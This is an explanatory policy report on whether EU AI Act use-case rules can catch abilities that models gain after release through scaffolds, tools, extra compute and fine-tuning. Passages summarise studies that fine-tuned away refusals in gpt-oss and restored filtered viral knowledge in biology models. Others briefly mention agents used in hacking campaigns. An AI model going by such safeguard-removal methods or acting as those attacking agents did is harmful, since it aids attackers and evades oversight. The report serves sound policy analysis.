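# Can use-case regulation catch AI capabilities that emerge only after fine-tuning or agent scaffolding?

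## What is use-case regulation, and how can an AI model gain abilities after release?

Use-case regulation bases legal duties on the purpose an artificial intelligence (AI) system serves, not on what the underlying model can do. Under such a rule, a company has to test and document software it sells for ranking job applicants, but has no duties for much the same software sold for ranking restaurant reviews. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

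Use-case regulation works best when someone can tell, at the time of sale, what a system is for and roughly what it can do. This is difficult with AI models because people keep changing them after their makers have finished. Customers train them further, connect them to other programs, or wrap them in software that lets them act unattended. A downstream capability gain is an ability or risk that appears only because someone changed, extended or ran a model differently after its maker finished it. Whether rules tied to purpose can catch such gains depends partly on how the gains arise and partly on how the law categorizes the technology.

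### Models and systems

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of data. Given some text, the model produces more text. A system is a product built from a model. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

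The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls this distinction "somewhat artificial". That is a fair criticism, since hardly anyone uses a model without some interface. But the distinction matters in law because the two carry different duties and often belong to different companies.

Suppose a developer releases a general chat model. A recruitment firm pays for access and uses it to build and sell a tool that ranks candidates from their uploaded CVs. Later, one of the firm's customers connects the same model to its office email and shared files, and lets it open attachments, reply to applicants and move documents. This last system is an agent, meaning that the model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with little human approval in between. All three products can run on identical weights, but a mistake by the chat model produces a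 bad paragraph, while the ranking tool can wrongly deny someone an interview and the agent can send a confidential file to a stranger.

### Four ways a finished model gains ability

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, which changes its weights. The recruitment firm might collect several thousand old CVs and its staff's decisions on them. For each CV, a training program compares the model's output with the staff's decision and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and fine-tune it on private machines without the maker seeing. Customers of a closed model can normally fine-tune it only through the maker's own service, if there is one.

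Tools can give a model new abilities without changing its weights. A tool is an outside program the model can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or an email account. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A model that is unreliable at long division can therefore use a calculator, and one that could only draft an email can now send it. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, treat the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model.

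A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, planning steps or repeated attempts without changing its weights. A typical scaffold runs in a loop. It prompts the model to break a goal into steps, executes the first step, feeds back the result, prompts the model to judge whether the step worked, and saves notes for later. The office agent is the old chat model inside such a loop. A small firm or a hobbyist can write a simple scaffold with ordinary programming skills.

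The remaining route is to use more computing time on each task. A user can let the model reason at greater length before it answers, or run it many times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem one time in ten would therefore have about an 88% chance of solving it at least once in twenty attempts. That figure is optimistic, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real attempts are not independent. Someone also has to recognise the good answer, which is easy when the answer is a computer program that can be tested, but hard when the task is to pick the best candidate for a job.

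The amount of ability each route adds varies greatly with the model and the task. The legally important difference between the routes is whether they change the model or the system. Fine-tuning changes the model and, according to Recital 97, can produce a new one. Tools and scaffolds change the system. Extra computing time may change neither, since the customer only changes a setting or pays for more attempts. A rule triggered only by new models would therefore miss most of these gains in ability, as would one triggered only by new products.

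### Why regulate uses?

There are two main alternatives to use-case regulation. Rules aimed at models attach duties to models with certain properties, such as the amount of computing power used to train them, whatever anyone later does with them. Rules aimed at companies attach duties to the developer as an organisation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends this second approach for the largest AI developers.

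Legislators have decent reasons to regulate uses, since the harm a model does depends heavily on how people use it. The same model can rank job applicants and write birthday invitations, and there is little reason to require compliance documents for the invitations. DATUREX's *Recital 26* (2024), a copy of another of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, states the general principle that the type and content of the rules should match the intensity and scope of the risk.

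Most uses also carry little risk. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, officials preparing the proposal estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The Commission published the proposal in April 2021, before general chat models were in wide use, so the estimate describes a market of mostly single-purpose software. It still shows that the drafters wanted a law that left most of the industry alone.

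Purposes also change more slowly than technology. Nannini and colleagues note that the AI Act does not define "agent". They think lawmakers omitted the term deliberately, relying on a functional definition of an AI system so that they would not have to rewrite the law for each new design. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on how it is built.

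The preference extends beyond Europe. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of AI bills in American states by the International Center for Law & Economics, found that most of this legislative activity does not regulate how AI systems are built.

Rules aimed at models also assume that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is the main source of progress. Caputo (2025) describes how regulators came to rely on pretraining because it consumes resources they can track and its scale roughly predicts what the resulting model can do, and warns of serious consequences for these rules if the assumption stops holding. Downstream gains are difficult for both use-case rules and model rules because they can change what a system does without changing its label, and what a model can do without another large training run.

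### The two halves of the AI Act

The AI Act is not a pure case of use-case regulation. Its larger half is, and sorts AI systems into four tiers.

The top tier of the EU AI Act consists of prohibited practices, which include certain kinds of social scoring and the use of systems that detect employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The second tier covers high-risk systems, which are either safety parts of certain regulated products, covered by Annex I, or systems for uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight sensitive areas. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider (the party that develops a system or model and supplies it under its own name) must manage risks, keep logs, control data quality, arrange for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. The third tier requires transparency. For example, a chatbot's provider must make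 sure that people know they are talking to a machine. Systems outside these three tiers have no obligations.

In the running example, the chat product belongs in the transparency tier. The ranking tool is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. The office agent is harder to place because its tier depends on how the law determines a system's purpose.

A separate, smaller part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whatever product they end up in. The 2021 proposal, as Aspen Digital describes it, centred on a system's intended purpose, and legislators added the chapter on models during the negotiations. The chapter's duties bind a model's provider regardless of how the model is used, and they continue to apply when the model becomes part of a system. The duties are heavier for systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that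 any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) belongs to this class, and the Commission can designate others.

An agent can therefore come under both halves at once. The European Commission confirms this in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, explaining that the existing definitions of system and model cover agents, which are not a separate legal category. It also calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

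### What applies now

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties. These were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, so the delay widened the gap between the start dates of the Act's two halves. The legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. The dates below follow the AI Act's *Article 113* as amended and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

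| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duties and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; Commission enforcement of the general-purpose rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
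| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I |

Under transitional rules, general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

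So as of December 2026 the recruitment firm has no high-risk duties under the Act for its ranking tool, while the developer of the underlying model may already face an investigation. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission can now demand information from providers of the most advanced models, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against risks, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It may soon use these powers for the first time. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month, over agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face and three other firms. The high-risk rules have no enforcement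 record yet, and for another year they can be judged only on their wording.

The Omnibus also changed some of that wording by narrowing the definition of a safety component. A part now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. This ties the high-risk tier more closely to what providers declare, although the definition still includes parts whose failure would endanger people or property.

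The new prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material are an exception, because they regulate a use but also take account of what a system can do. They cover systems intended to produce such material, and also systems for which it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. Declaring an innocent purpose therefore does not exempt a provider. Under the recital on these prohibitions, providers should also allow for people circumventing the safeguards "without significant technical modification". On a natural reading, a provider is more clearly responsible for users who find a clever prompt than for users who retrain the weights.

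### Four tests for catching a capability

A law can mention a danger and still do nothing about it. For a rule to catch a downstream capability gain in any useful sense, it has to pass four tests:

1. The rule must cover the changed system. A duty that applies to recruitment tools reaches the office agent only if the law treats recruitment as one of the agent's purposes.
2. Something must trigger the rule. The law needs an event to respond to, such as a sale, a reassessment or an incident report, and a customer who connects a model to an inbox one afternoon may not produce any.
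3. The rule must bind someone able to act. The model's developer could retrain it or restrict access but may know nothing of the inbox. The customer knows about the inbox and may have no means of testing the model.
4. The rule must act before harm occurs. A fine after a leak may discourage the next one, but the confidential file has already gone.

A rule has to pass all four tests, because even an excellent definition is of little use if nothing triggers it. Whether the rule is worth its cost is a separate question, and a rule that catches everything could still fail on that point. The next sections apply the tests to the Act's two halves and to the alternatives, starting with the size of the gains that a rule would have to catch.

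## How much can tools, agent wrappers and extra computing time add to a finished model?

Tools, scaffolds and extra computing time can raise a model's test score by anywhere from zero to tens of percentage points without changing its weights. The gain depends on the model, the task and how poor the earlier setup was. Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because a ten-point gain on a mathematics exam may represent much more progress than the same gain on a coding test.

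### Measuring gains in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for measuring enhancements, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from an enhancement. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need an estimated training compute of *C′* to reach the same score, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

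Suppose a test score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, and a scaffold adds 15 points. The scaffold then raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^1.5, or about 32. With the scaffold, a model trained with 10^24 operations would score like one trained with 3.2 × 10^25, which is above the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, even though the first model's actual training compute has not changed.

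The compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on how much more training improves the test score. If the score rose by only 5 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the same scaffold would have a gain of 10^3, or 1,000. At 20 points per tenfold increase, the gain would be under 6. So a huge gain can mean that the scaffold is very good, or just that more training does little for that test.

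Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They worked from published results and found that most enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. However, most of the techniques they reviewed involved some further training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. A few entries left the weights alone:

- Putting a few solved examples in the prompt was worth more than 26-fold on one language test and less on others. It made the model 5 to 50 times as expensive to run.
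- Prompting the model to think step by step was worth more than 9-fold on many tests, at about 10 times the running cost.
- An agent scaffold called LATS was worth more than 10-fold on a coding test, at about 80 times the running cost.

Many of these figures are lower bounds, and the paper expresses little confidence in any single one. The gains were also often narrow, whereas more training tends to improve performance generally. Some of the figures are also dated. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step by default, so adding that technique can't produce the ninefold gain again.

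The paper's point about cost has held up better. It put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organisations could afford. A scaffold needs no training run, so far more people can extend a model than can build one.

### Gains from outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that "non-model gains" are making it harder for developers to find a model's dangerous abilities before release. Most of them work at Google DeepMind and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They divide non-model gains into inference, systems and asset gains. This matters for policy because "model-level governance", their term for measures that depend on what a model can do, works only if developers can find those abilities before release. Such measures include tests for dangerous abilities and controls on access to a model's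 weights.

Inference gain is the improvement a model gets from more computing power at the time of use, and it lets weaker models catch up with stronger ones. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini using a technique for scaling up this computation. Safeguards on a closed model protect less if a malicious user can download an open one and run it for longer.

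Systems gain is the added capability that comes from tools, prompts and scaffolds. The paper also counts fine-tuning for a narrow use, although that changes the model's weights. Its main example is Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. Big Sleep became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's developers. A harmful example is the scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in autumn 2025. A developer can keep a closed model's weights on its own servers, but anyone can copy a scaffold once its design is known.

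Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its testers did not have, such as classified data on software flaws, unpublished data on pathogens or specialised hardware. There is little evidence for its size. The paper cites Davidson and colleagues for improvements equivalent to a thousandfold increase in training compute, but their estimates of that size all involved further training, so they are weak evidence of what a model gains from only reading secret data.

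Some of the proposals would adapt model-level governance. Developers would estimate what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of looking for the most it can do. They would work with outside testers and security agencies, follow public leaderboards after release, and test again when someone finds a better technique. Goemans and colleagues also want forecasts of how much of a model's ability remains untapped.

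Other proposals go beyond the model, including duties for companies whose systems add a lot to the underlying model, rules for AI developers as organisations, identifiers and access limits for agents, monitoring by cloud providers, and general preparation for attacks that get through. According to the paper, cloud monitoring on the required scale probably would not be legally or commercially viable, and most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully extend what AI can do. A regulator would have to find the few that do among a very large number of systems.

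Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. They accept that model-level rules remain relevant, and argue only that other rules are needed as well. That seems right, but their evidence is mostly examples of success, which can't show how large the gains usually are.

### The same model in different scaffolds

To measure what a scaffold adds, we need experiments that hold the model fixed. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. The second splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third has the model write a full plan before it uses any tools.

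On the harder of the two levels tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault at the provider. If those runs count as failures, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds is 14 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from about 69% with ReAct to 86% with the plan-first scaffold. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the choice of scaffold changed the score by only 6 points.

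ReAct came with a different set of tools, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. This flaw matters scientifically, but regulators can mostly ignore it because neither the loop nor the tools change the model's weights.

ReAct made about 22 tool calls per attempt on the harder level, compared with about 6 for the plan-first scaffold. But better results did not necessarily cost more. Gemini's best combination was also the cheapest in the study, at $0.23 per correct answer, while Anthropic's models cost between $0.52 and $1.20. A scaffold can also hurt performance. On the easier level, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% with the plan-first scaffold, about half its best score.

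Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found similarly mixed effects in data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that prices for a fixed level of performance fall about tenfold a year, so a saving that large equals roughly two years of progress. Other models got worse or more expensive in a new scaffold. Most of the comparisons use a single general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and a better baseline would have made the gains smaller.

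The best-checked result for an outside company's wrapper comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize (2025) verified a wrapper that Poetiq had built for Gemini 3 Pro. It runs a refinement loop, which repeatedly generates candidate answers, checks them and revises them. The model's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

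ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds on games that are not public. In the standard scaffold, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The second preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations into summaries. At the model's highest reasoning setting, the second scaffold raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the run's cost from $26,098 to $17,332. At the low reasoning setting, it raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%.

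OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes as settings in the company's ordinary developer interface, so they required no new agent. They raised the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The settings arguably removed a handicap rather than adding an ability, but anyone who had relied on the official score would still have underestimated the model.

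The scoring formula also exaggerates some of these differences. For each level, it divides a good human player's move count by the model's and squares the result. A model that completes every level but takes 26% more moves than the human baseline scores about 63%. Part of a large jump in score can therefore come from fewer wasted moves, though unfinished levels also lower scores.

Small teams can get large gains too. In *PRO-LONG* (2026), Fox, Wang and two colleagues at Duke University started with ordinary coding agents that could already read files and run programs. They added a prompt of about 30 lines and a log of every move and its result, which the agents could search with code. Average scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose by 15.7 to 21.0 points across three leading models.

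The main negative result is from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent should complete at a given rate, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for commercial coding agents over METR's own fairly plain scaffolds, which many people suspected were causing it to underrate models. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, so neither was clearly better. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's own scaffold in only 14.5%.

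These commercial agents are mostly built to work with a person checking in, which METR's tests don't include, so they may do better in an office. Gundlach and colleagues also found exceptionally high scores for Claude models in Claude Code on a different test. Still, the METR result suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a competent scaffold at all, and that improving it further may add little. The largest gains above mostly started from a setup with an obvious weakness, such as no memory.

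### The same model with more computing time

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger computing budgets than usual. They measured these budgets in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The models worked in one simple scaffold, summarised their earlier work when it got too long, and could submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs, they received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

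| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
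| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

On the two tests with large average gains, results differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Gains on the two software tests were small because the usual budgets were already large. AISI reports elsewhere that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench by about 25%, so most of the benefit came below the budget where the table's comparison starts. This doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where the models had over 600 times the usual budget and hardly improved.

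On some tests, extra computing time helps much more when models get feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the models learned whether their answers were right, and 8.3 when they did not. Most users can't give a model that feedback because they don't know the right answer. Hacking often provides it, since a break-in either works or fails, so extra computing time should be unusually useful in cybersecurity.

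In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models kept improving as they were given more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues included 71 short hacking exercises with a budget of 50 million tokens each, and all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found no plateau on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network.

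AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so further gains quickly get expensive. If each doubling added 3 points, for example, a 15-point gain would take five doublings, or 32 times the tokens, and a 30-point gain would take ten doublings, or 1,024 times the tokens. A well-funded attacker can therefore gain a good deal of ability this way, much more than an amateur with little money.

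### OpenClaw, a wrapper in everyday use

Many of the scaffolds above are research projects, but OpenClaw, an open-source agent that was not made by any of the leading model companies, became popular in early 2026. People run it on their own computers with a model of their choice and can connect it to their files and messaging accounts, much like the office agent in the running example.

OpenClaw is unimpressive as a puzzle solver. In a May 2026 run listed on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw to play the public ARC-AGI-3 games, with memory and the ability to run code. OpenClaw scored 5.2%, at a cost of $2,912. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) gives 1.5% as the best verified score for a frontier model at the end of June. The verified scores come from a harder set of games, so OpenClaw may account for little of the difference. In March, the Duke team reported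 50.2% on the public games for an earlier agent.

OpenClaw mainly adds access to other programs and accounts. Compute-equivalent gain cannot measure this, because extra training cannot give a model the password to someone's inbox. For everyday harms such as the leaked applicant file, access probably matters more than benchmark scores, and an agent with low scores may well be more likely to attach the wrong document.

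### Do the gains last, and do they carry over?

One reason to worry less is that newer models absorb what scaffolds used to add. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its games, traces step-by-step reasoning from an outside wrapper around GPT-3 to OpenAI's o1, which has the technique built in. It expects the best general ideas to keep moving from wrappers into models. Poetiq's wrapper quickly lost most of its advantage for the same reason. In December 2025, the month ARC Prize announced the wrapper's score of 54% at $31 per puzzle, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which reached 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle without such a wrapper, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

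New models seem to leave room for new scaffolds, so on current evidence, waiting for better models will not close the gap between what developers' tests find and what outsiders can achieve. Downstream gains would mostly be a problem of timing if the next model always had the same ability without the scaffold, because the developer's tests would then pick it up some months later. Poetiq put its system around GPT-5.2 and reported 75%, though not on the official test set, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Starace found that on the harder tasks Opus gained the most of Anthropic's three models, despite having predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reach higher scores when they have large budgets.

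The doubts about real tasks are more serious. *ARC-AGI-3* describes scaffolds built by researchers who had seen only three of the public games. With one scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A developer who reported only the first game would appear to have made a huge gain. Critics raised the same doubt about Poetiq, whose method suits puzzles with a clear right answer. Vendors' own figures need particular care. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score using Claude Opus 5, against 30.16% for the model alone, but the first figure appears to come from the 25 public games and the second from a leaderboard that uses harder ones.

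Yet some gains clearly carry over to practice, as when Big Sleep found a flaw in real software. But a scaffold can test a program far more easily than a choice of job candidate, so the measured gains are probably a better guide to hacking and programming than to recruitment and many of the other judgements on the AI Act's high-risk list. For those uses, access to tools and data may be the bigger change.

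The remaining counter-argument, that developers can test with strong scaffolds themselves, is partly convincing. OpenAI knew better than ARC Prize how to configure its own model, and METR's plain scaffolds compared well with the specialised ones. Starace points out that running even one alternative scaffold is an easy way to find out whether a score is fragile. If developers did this routinely, they would find many of the gains in this section before release.

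Tests would still miss some capabilities. Covering large token budgets is expensive, because each further step in performance requires twice as many tokens as the one before. Scaffolds also keep changing after the test. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that developers update scaffolds much faster than they retrain models, and that an update can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. Models have also begun to write scaffolds, which makes searching for a good one cheaper for developers and everyone else. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had frontier models build and revise their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3. The results ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and later revisions did not reliably preserve what earlier ones could do.

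Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer. Developers would apply protective measures while a model was still some way below the dangerous level, to allow for later enhancements. The right size for the buffer is hard to choose. On GAIA's harder level, it would have needed to be about 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 28 for Opus 4.7. Before the tests, Starace predicted that the strongest models would need the smallest buffer.

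## What has fine-tuning added to released models, and what has it removed?

Fine-tuning can give a model a new ability or restore one that its maker withheld (usually by leaving certain material out of the training data). It can also remove safeguards, such as trained refusals of dangerous requests, and so expose abilities the model already had. Any of these changes can raise the same test score, but they call for different precautions. A maker can fairly easily check before release what its model does without refusals, whereas a new ability may depend on data or techniques that nobody has tried yet.

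### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not train such a model from scratch but could train it much further. They used OpenAI's own software for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. They also gave the model a web browser and, for the hacking tasks, a command line, so the results reflect these tools as well as the new weights.

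They compared the result with three competing open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High" in its safety framework. In biology, "High" means that a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The biology scores rose substantially, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browser. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four in-house tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with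 SecureBio, a nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

Fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. Training it on 264 exercises raised its score on professional-level ones by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so refusals weren't hiding any ability that fine-tuning could expose. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or dropping a promising approach too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent. Other techniques, including more attempts at each step, added no more than four points.

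According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. It released the gpt-oss models but not the versions it had fine-tuned to be dangerous.

I think most readers would find this a reasonable basis for a release, but it has limits. OpenAI was judging its own product, and it did not fine-tune the rival models, so their worst case remains unknown. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level. gpt-oss is also now an old model, so its result is weak evidence about stronger open-weight models. More recently, *Eliciting Harmful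 Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reported that fine-tuning raised the scores of four open-weight models on tasks related to chemical weapons.

### Restoring what the maker left out

Some makers of biological models try to keep an ability out by withholding training data. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that predicts DNA sequences much as a chat model predicts text. Its makers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, so that it would not help anyone design a human virus. But anyone who has the weights can try to add the ability by fine-tuning the model on those genomes.

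In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of harmful human viruses, using four Nvidia H100 chips. Their main measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next symbol. DNA has four letters, so a perplexity of 4 amounts to guessing. On 12 human viruses outside the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning lowered the model's median perplexity from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant.

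On the 110 genomes used for fine-tuning, perplexity fell much further, to 2.16, but some of that drop may be memorisation. The model also improved on a harder prediction task about a virus absent from all its training data. It scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so fine-tuning recovered some ability, but an existing specialised tool scored 0.8.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found faster recovery in some cases. After fine-tuning that took less than one hour of H100 time, Evo 2 predicted a virus species missing from the fine-tuning data about as well as it predicted harmless DNA, if the data included close relatives of that species. With only more distant relatives, the improvement was modest in one test and negligible in another. A longer run raised the correlation between the model's predictions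 and the measured effects of mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the level of a model trained without such a filter. They also found that the unmodified Evo 2 already held much of this information internally, so the filter had not fully removed it. They still consider the model's abilities too limited to exploit readily.

Filtering did much better in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. The filter used less than 1% of the training compute and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on the kind of text they had removed, and the models still did poorly on questions about biological threats. By contrast, safeguards that developers add after the main training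 usually fail within a few hundred steps.

This protection had a large gap, though, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, as it would for an agent with a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information with a search engine may not need the model. Adding another safeguard made the models worse at using such text, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The questions also tested factual knowledge, which is only one part of what a dangerous project would need.

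Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, got a more discouraging result. They trained protein language models on data without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing proteins. Fine-tuning almost entirely restored the lost performance, for less than $80 even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might still be a serious obstacle for much larger models.

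The two papers seem to disagree about *Deep Ignorance*. Maiwald and colleagues say that fine-tuning on 305 million tokens is enough to recover the lost ability, and estimate that one such run would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues report in the original paper that their models resisted fine-tuning of that length, which would mean that the $50 attack mostly failed. This is only mildly reassuring, since an attacker could easily spend ten times as much.

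The length of the fine-tuning may explain part of the difference. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, while Maiwald and colleagues needed up to 0.4%. A longer attack on the language models might therefore have worked, but the protein result does not show that it would have, because learning facts from text is very different from learning patterns in proteins.

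Lightly filtering training data may have no measurable effect. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data before training gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

### How easily safeguards disappear

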